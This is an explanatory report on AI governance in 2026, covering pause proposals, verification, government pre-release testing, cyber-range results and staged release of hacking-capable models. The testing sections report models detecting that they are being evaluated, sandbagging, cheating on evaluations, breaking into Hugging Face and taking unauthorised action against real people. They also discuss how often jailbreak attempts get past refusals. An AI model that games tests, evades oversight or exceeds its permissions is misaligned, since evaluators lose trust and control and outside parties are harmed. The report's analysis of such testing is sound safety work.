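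Competitors that agree to limit their progress may also break antitrust law, so Amodei asked for a waiver. Pachocki has since suggested that developers commit to common limits based partly on perplexity, and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

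Larsen and colleagues support the idea but see two weaknesses. A lab could cheat on the measure, since a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Researchers would also keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using, and a lab that left the agreement could use this "overhang" of methods all at once.

President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. Within three days of the September essay, he had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down, and that this would take little time to set up. If so, the government has a way to slow development, but the president doesn't want to use it. His administration has taken smaller steps, including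 a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which labs agreed to develop common safety standards.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The criticism had some basis, because Amodei asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay. He wants America to slow down and keep its lead, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China would bear the burden of both.

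Other Chinese texts take the danger more seriously. "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit China to slowing down. But if the race model from Leuven is right, fear of catastrophe would change a laggard's behaviour, and the essay suggests that the Party now feels some of that fear.

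### What an enforceable limit would need

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, each would want proof that the other was keeping to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block any training run above a set amount of compute. It mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible ceiling, and 10²⁰ operations a second as a speed at which a cluster of chips would attract scrutiny.

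These numbers leave little time to react. A cluster that fast needs about 100,000 H100s, and at full speed it would reach the ceiling in

10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Real training runs use chips less efficiently and might need three days. An inspector who heard about an illegal run a week after it began would arrive too late, so the proposal relies on prevention. It combines hardware that enforces a limit, records of who holds every chip, and laws on production and sales. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these to the legs of a tripod, because all three are needed. The hardware doesn't exist yet, and on the timetable for on-chip controls it won't be widespread until about 2032. Regulators would also have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improve.

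That is why some proposals restrict research as well as training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both. Research is much harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

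Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that cheated by making a discovery in secret would still want a big cluster to test and use it. Inspectors could make this harder by checking training code at the known big clusters for unfamiliar methods. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research. He puts most faith in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for secret projects, and in automated code review for declared labs. Whistleblowing has a working model in the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

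Secret data centres remain the hardest problem in verifying a pause, and automating AI research will make it worse. A covert project today needs rare experts, any of whom might reveal it, but once AI systems can do the research, it will need only chips. If governments wait for proof that AI can automate research before they negotiate, an agreement will be harder to verify.

A waiting period like Anthropic's would be easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a scheme in which a lab sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. The lab may then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The hash proves which version the lab declared and when. To check that nobody used the model early, the auditor would also need the lab's internal records.

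### Earlier cases of restraint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argued that people have often held back valuable technologies. Her examples include nuclear power, human cloning and a vaccine against strep A, whose trials American regulators blocked for decades while the disease killed about half a million people a year. She also cited the biologists who suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, until a conference at Asilomar in California produced safety rules the following year.

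These cases show that people don't always build whatever is useful, but they are weaker evidence that rivals in an AI race would stop. The gene-splicing pause lasted months, involved a small community of mostly publicly funded scientists, and put little money at risk. Genetic editing of human embryos is a closer parallel to AI, since most countries hold back from it without a treaty, and in 2019 a Chinese court imprisoned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies. But an edited child would take decades to give a country any advantage, whereas the US and Chinese governments both expect AI to do so within years.

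In arms control, where rivals had more at stake, agreements depended on what each side could detect. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which the parties couldn't reliably detect from a distance. The later SALT agreements, which Amodei cites as a model for a speed limit on AI, capped missiles that satellites could count. Satellites can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions. Bans on things states couldn't see have a worse record. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

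*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful. It argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have often made efforts on the necessary scale when they wanted something enough. This is a fair answer to doubts about whether governments would try. It is a weaker answer to the problem of detection, although a frightened government would accept inspections that it refuses today.

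### The board that could not stop its own company

Even inside one lab, the people with the authority to stop work may be unable to do so. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, so on paper it was freer to act than most boards.

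The company's staff and its main backer did not accept the decision. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had invested about $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The directors could have kept the company's name and legal control of its models, but the people who knew how to build the next one would have been working at Microsoft, using its chips. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

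The case is weaker evidence about safety pauses than people often suppose. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Staff might react differently to a temporary halt after an accident, especially if they themselves had called for the power to slow down, as many did in July 2026. But the directors had given employees almost no explanation and had no agreement with Microsoft about what would happen if the board used its power, so they had no way to counter Microsoft's offer.

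## Testing models before release

Outsiders can still examine a model after a lab has built it and before customers get it. But the two government testers, CAISI and UK AISI, can't demand access to a model or forbid its release.

### A government test from start to finish

The lab and the government agree on terms before testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since the Biden administration. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit their models too, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

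The lab then gives the testers access to the model, often in a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it alone would show how often the model refuses, but not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Testers check the safeguards separately by trying to trick the model into helping.

UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. Its hacking tests start with short puzzles that each need one skill. Harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. An AI agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it alone over many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it,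 in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

The lab can use the results to repair weak safeguards, and the UK government says its institute, UK AISI, already helps companies do this before their systems reach many users. The institute also publishes many of its findings. After testing, the lab decides whether to postpone the release, limit it to certain customers at first, or go ahead unchanged.

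### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had favoured a hands-off approach to AI, but the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed his officials. He planned to sign an order on testing on 21 May 2026, then postponed it because he feared it might weaken the United States against China. He signed on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives agencies 60 days to set up a procedure:

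1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models cross the threshold. These become "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
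4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so agencies could have more than 30 days before the public gets it. News reports often wrongly describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The benchmark covers only hacking, although CAISI also looks at risks such as biological weapons.

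The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that labs still can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The NSA could presumably test any model already on sale, but the order gives it no way to demand an unreleased one. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, finds no penalty for labs that stay out, but warns that they may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

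The government was using stronger pressure before the framework existed. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and in late June OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. Lee (2026) concluded that the US now has a de facto model licensing system. Mondaq's *License To Model* likewise describes a voluntary framework that rests on the threat of export controls. A lab that has seen what happened to a competitor may not feel free to decline to take part.

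Officials had finished the framework by 3 August, but a White House official gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and that it was unclear which models it covered and whether participating labs could share models with other governments.

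Officials have a reason for some secrecy, because a public benchmark would show foreign hackers what the NSA considers possible. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long combined public thresholds with classified assessments. A chip company can calculate whether its product needs a licence, but a lab can only ask the government about its model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which have cleared staff and secure buildings and take no money from the labs.

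Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* takes a more relaxed view, arguing that the government has little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. It describes the framework mainly as a way to give the government more time to prepare for what is coming. That may well be right. If so, the framework would be useful for defending networks, but the public should not treat participation in it as a safety check.

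### Fewer public results and a dispute over British access

In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the officials also had CAISI remove the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models internally.

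The halt was not complete. In July CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be about level with an American model released six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and it assessed Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. In October the company Scale released a chemistry benchmark made in partnership with CAISI, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says should help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. But both July assessments were of Chinese models, and the labs that had agreed to early testing were American.

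The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that one director lost the job within days in April and the next resigned after a few months. The centre, now called CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the government planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

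UK AISI had more money and a larger testing team, but it depended on American companies for models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. The institute's director said in a letter quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that UK AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

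Washington then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode was public for less than three weeks, but it showed that British ministers had less control than they may have thought. They had built the best-funded government testing body in the world, but an American official could cut off its supply of models with a request that had no legal force.

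In early December 2026, American labs can let either government test a model early, but neither requires it. Two members of Congress introduced a bill in November that would make NSA review compulsory. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

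### What UK AISI found in December

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Unlike the institute's earlier simulated networks, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of the network's research section in every run they completed.

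Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished (an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, typically needed about 15 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed about 43 hours and $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

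Luck is unlikely to explain 12 successes in a row, because a model that succeeded only 75% of the time would achieve that about 3% of the time (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03). It is harder to judge how closely the test conditions resemble a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists those conditions, and the right-hand column below gives their likely effect.

| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
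|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do, but not what someone could do after stealing the weights |
| Automatic protection ran, but no person or AI responded to the attack | Overstates success against a company with a capable security team |
| A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords | Overstates success, because the models could skip the first break-in |
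| Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked recent updates | Overstates success against the best-maintained networks |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old leftover systems | Unclear, since old systems often help attackers but cloud services add different defences |
| The models worked alone, on a limited budget | Understates what a skilled human with the model could do |

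Most of these conditions made the attack easier, so the result does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended bank. But the model did invent and test its own methods against a hardened network, which no model had done on UK AISI's earlier ranges. The institute thinks the models' real abilities probably exceed what it measured.

### From an ability to a prediction of harm

An attacker who wants to repeat Zero Energy on a real company has to get the model to comply, find a way into the network, and avoid its defenders or act faster than they do. The test measured what happens between entering the network and taking control of it.

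Safeguards affect the first of these tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that try to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can try again, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%.

Real attempts to get around the safeguards aren't independent, because a trick that fails once will often fail again. OpenAI also watches high-risk accounts more closely, so repeated attempts may get a user caught. Preventing harm therefore depends as much on that monitoring as on the refusal rate, and a test of the model alone can't measure how well the monitoring works.

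An ability test also doesn't measure how many people want to attack, or how quickly their targets will fix their software. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, warned against reading Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he called it a significant step up and told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That seems the right use of the result, since defenders can tell that an assessment from 2025 is out of date without a precise forecast.

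### Why a failed attempt proves less than a success

Testers can prove that a model is able to break into a network by getting it to do so, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model is unable to, because the testers may not have found the right tools, instructions or compute budget. UK AISI found that raising an agent's compute budget changes its measured ability, including the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

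Testers can also miss a capability by running too few attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of completing an attack each time it tries. If testers run it 10 times, there is about a 60% chance that it will fail every time, and they may well conclude that it can't do the task. An attacker who runs it 100 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A typical Zero Energy run cost $168, so 100 runs at that price would cost $16,800.

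Different tests can also give very different impressions of the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges involving unknown flaws in real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the challenges it classed as elite. On its own, this might suggest that the model still had some way to go against the best-protected targets, but its results on UK AISI's hardest range showed no such gap. Both findings can be right because they come from different kinds of test.

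In August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra has reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches that level if, among other possibilities, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A lab that acts once it can no longer rule out a dangerous ability will usually act earlier than one that waits for proof of it.

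#### Models that behave differently when tested

A test is most useful if the model would behave the same way outside it. UK AISI once placed an AI agent in a sealed test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute and one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual, or hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

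This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because a model can fake good conduct or incompetence, but it is hard to fake a break-in. Models can still cheat, and UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by an unintended shortcut may get credit for skills it never used, so testers have to check how it got there. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens (pieces of text), far more than a person can read, so testers need software, and often other AI models, to find the parts that matter.

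#### Tests that age quickly

Kinniment and colleagues at METR found in November that models' abilities are also getting harder to measure as they grow. METR's time horizons depend on timing people on each task, which is slow when a task takes them more than a day. Tasks that long also rarely have one correct answer that a computer can check.

A test may be too easy by the time it is ready. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can handle grows by a factor of about 2.6 in that time. The institute's mistaken prediction about its own range shows that even specialists can make a test too easy.

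Testers then have little time to use what they have built. Twelve runs at GPT-6 Astra's pace, one after another, would take three weeks out of a maximum of 30 days. Testers can run them side by side, but they still have to study the results, repeat anything that looks odd and leave the lab time to respond. The lab may also keep changing the model in the meantime, and testers can be confident in a result only for the version they tested. UK AISI's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, used a pre-release snapshot.

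### Whether release is the right moment

A lab's own staff and agents may use a model for months before customers do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation inside the company. A government test timed to public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

OpenAI has since described an earlier check for GPT-6 Astra, a required alignment evaluation that could block the model's use inside the company. It also monitored everything its agents did, including their written reasoning. The timing of this check is better, but the company still controls it. The government's framework, as described in the June order, measures a model's hacking ability rather than its tendency to act without permission, and doesn't require access to the model before internal use.

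Moving government tests earlier would have drawbacks. Labs train many versions of a model and release few of them, and CAISI could not examine them all on $10 million a year. Earlier access would also expose the labs' most valuable secrets to more people. A workable compromise might be for government testers to examine a model once before the lab gives it broad access to the lab's own computers, and again before release only if it has changed a lot.

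Testing can also cause incidents. UK AISI disclosed that during a routine exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened security, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access. A testing body that can't contain the models it examines adds to the risk it is meant to measure, so part of any testing budget has to pay for isolation.

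### Does passing a test mean clearance?

A completed test gives neither legal protection nor proof of safety, though some people in industry and government treat it as permission to release. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the Commerce Department has a testing agreement with Anthropic, yet ordered Fable 5 suspended even though the government had tested it before launch. CAISI and the bureau that issued the order are both part of the department.

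A test probably can't give clearance under the present framework, because the order creates no approval to grant and labs don't know in advance which results would satisfy the officials. For protection, a lab would need a written decision that binds the agencies able to act against it, and an explanation of what new evidence would reopen the matter. Even then, someone could find a new way past the safeguards the day after release.

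### Is testing empty without a power to block?

The opposite belief is that a test changes nothing if the testers can't stop a release. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the November bill, argues that voluntary testing can't replace mandatory review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The best way to check this belief is to look for releases that a test changed or delayed.

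- **GPT-5.6.** OpenAI restricted access for about two weeks in the summer of 2026 while the government reviewed the model, De Mooy reports. The delay was real, but it came just after the action against Anthropic, so fear of export controls probably did much of the work.
- **GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its own tests could not rule out a Critical hacking ability. It also submitted the model for US government review, according to CBS News, and UK AISI tested it before release. OpenAI's own tests are the only ones with a public link to the change.
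- **Mythos.** Anthropic withheld this model because of what it could do, months before any framework existed.

These cases are some evidence that voluntary tests have an effect. They are weaker evidence that testing by CAISI and UK AISI does, because none of them shows a lab delaying a release solely because of a government tester's finding. Such delays may have happened without becoming public, since labs have little reason to announce that an outsider found a serious problem, and the US framework doesn't require anyone to publish results or name the participants. That secrecy also makes it impossible to count the cases in which a lab saw a bad result and released the model anyway.

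A test can also be useful without affecting a model's release. Both Astra models already had public versions when UK AISI published its Zero Energy result, and the institute did not ask anyone to withdraw them. The result gave hospitals, banks and software companies a reason to fix their systems sooner. They can act on such results only if they hear about them, so the halt to CAISI's public reports may have done more harm than CAISI's lack of power to block releases.

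Gottheimer's argument is strongest for a lab that has no policy of its own, doesn't fear the government and wants to release quickly. No voluntary test will stop that lab. For other labs, the effect of a test depends largely on what they have promised to do about a bad result. Before the first run, a lab and its testers could agree in writing on which findings would delay the release and for how long. Outsiders could then tell whether the test had changed anything.

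## Deciding whether and how to release a model

Once a lab has tested a model, it decides who may use it. It has four main options, listed here from easiest to hardest to reverse.

| Release choice | What the lab can still see | What it can still change | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | What its staff and agents do, if it keeps good records | The model, its filters and its permissions | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
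| Selected partners | Who the partners are and how they use the model | Filters, permissions and the list of partners | Access, but not what partners have already learned |
| Public access through the lab's servers | Requests and accounts, though users can lie about who they are | Filters, prices and the version on offer | Access, but not the answers that rivals have collected |
| Open weights | Only what users choose to publish | Future versions | Nothing |

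A lab can reverse a partner programme only if the partners use the model on the lab's servers. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

After an open release, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or repair the safeguards on every copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can often undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Open release also benefits users, because they can run the model privately and adapt it, and the developer can't alter or discontinue their copy.

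Labs can also combine these options. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave vetted security teams a version with fewer, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

A lab that has doubts about a model has reason to release it to a small group first, because it can always widen access later but may not be able to narrow it again. While access is limited, however, the lab loses income and learns less about how people misuse the model, and defenders outside the group can't use it. Using a model only internally still carries risks, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

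### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at a cautious release with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and disinformation, so it published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By August, two master's students at Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 of computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

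Critics concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. They seem to have been right, but that doesn't settle whether staged release works, since a harmless model would have done little damage however it was released. The delay did give outside researchers nine months to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text.

The danger of releasing a model was easier to demonstrate in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company did not release the model to the public because it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous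 outputs.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

This choice of partners left out most of the organisations least able to defend themselves. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points to schools, hospitals and utilities, and to European governments that wondered why a private American company was making decisions about their national security. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

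Anthropic did not fully control who had access to Mythos. The White House reportedly opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations as partners. At least one group also got into the model without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. With levels like these, a lab can widen access in small steps without opening a model to everyone. Anthropic has kept this programme separate from general release, which it paused for new frontier models in November.

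### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks, according to the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and published these figures for high- and critical-severity flaws.

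| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers had confirmed them as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

*The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked, because maintainers asked to receive them directly.*

If the checked flaws are typical, about 62% of the 6,202, or nearly 3,900, are real and serious, and maintainers had patched about 2% of those. That share was bound to be low at that point, because software makers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. But maintainers were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

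In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail. Some secrecy was unavoidable, because Anthropic can't safely describe a flaw that attackers could still use, but it meant that outsiders had to take most of the early totals on trust.

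Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports him. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but these organisations had also started to spend far more on looking for flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos found only one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms.

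Epoch AI found that Mythos was a much clearer advance in writing exploits, which are working attacks on a known flaw, than in finding flaws. Attackers need exploits more than defenders do, although an exploit also helps a defender prove that a flaw is real. Withholding Mythos therefore held back a rare ability that was especially useful to attackers, while defenders could have done much of the search for flaws with models already on sale. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used the public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

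A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. A report summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, built working attacks, at about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. To make the most of a head start, defenders therefore need to speed up updates as well as find flaws.

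### How long the head start lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would release a model with similar hacking ability in six to 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos completed it in 3.

Those results made the lead look shorter than it was. Epoch AI notes that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and that several tests had become too easy to show a difference between the two models. After combining about fifteen tests, it put the April version of Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The gap of roughly four months is well short of Anthropic's lower estimate but much more than a few weeks.

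GPT-5.5 also had safeguards. Open-weight models are a better comparison for measuring how long criminals lacked access to Mythos-level hacking, because users can remove any safeguards from these models.

#### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later published its weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. The British and American government testers examined it first. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model gets credit for every stage it reaches on the way to running any code it likes on the target, the most serious outcome. These are the results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

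| Measure | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model |
| Flaws that led to full code execution | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 for the best closed models |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 for the best closed models; 11 for GLM-5.2 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best closed models |

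Kimi K3 was clearly behind. A model that succeeded 60% of the time would have only about a 0.2% chance of one success or fewer in ten attempts. The result on code execution is less conclusive, since a model with a 7% chance on each flaw would still fail on all 41 about 5% of the time.

The assessment was preliminary, and its overall score for Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would find those models less helpful than the table suggests. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a route its designers had deliberately left open, so one success shows only that Kimi K3 can take over a small, poorly defended network once somebody has given it access.

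#### The gap in months

Kimi K3's progress on the network suggests a lag of roughly five months. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February and, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reached step 16 on average with the same computing budget.

Broader estimates are similar. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of 4 months since January 2026. In hacking, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The latest estimate, which Epoch AI published on 16 October, is that GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind. UK AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

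If open-weight models stay 6 to 7 months behind, an open-weight model should match April's Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. But Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models continue on their own trend without a similar jump, they will take 13 or 14 months to match it, until May or June 2027. UK AISI warns that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump.

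Both dates measure the delay against publishing the weights in April, which Anthropic was never likely to do. Its realistic alternative was to sell filtered access, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Criminals would then have had to get past the filters, so withholding Mythos altogether probably achieved less than those months suggest.

### How abilities spread anyway

Withholding a model can't stop another lab from making the same advance. GPT-5.5 came too soon after Mythos for OpenAI to have copied it, since training takes months and only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos.

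Distillation depends much more on what the leading lab does. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to the allegation, which remains unproven. A rival can distil any model it can query often enough, whether or not the weights are public. Restricting a model to vetted partners makes this much harder, so it can slow rivals as well as criminals.

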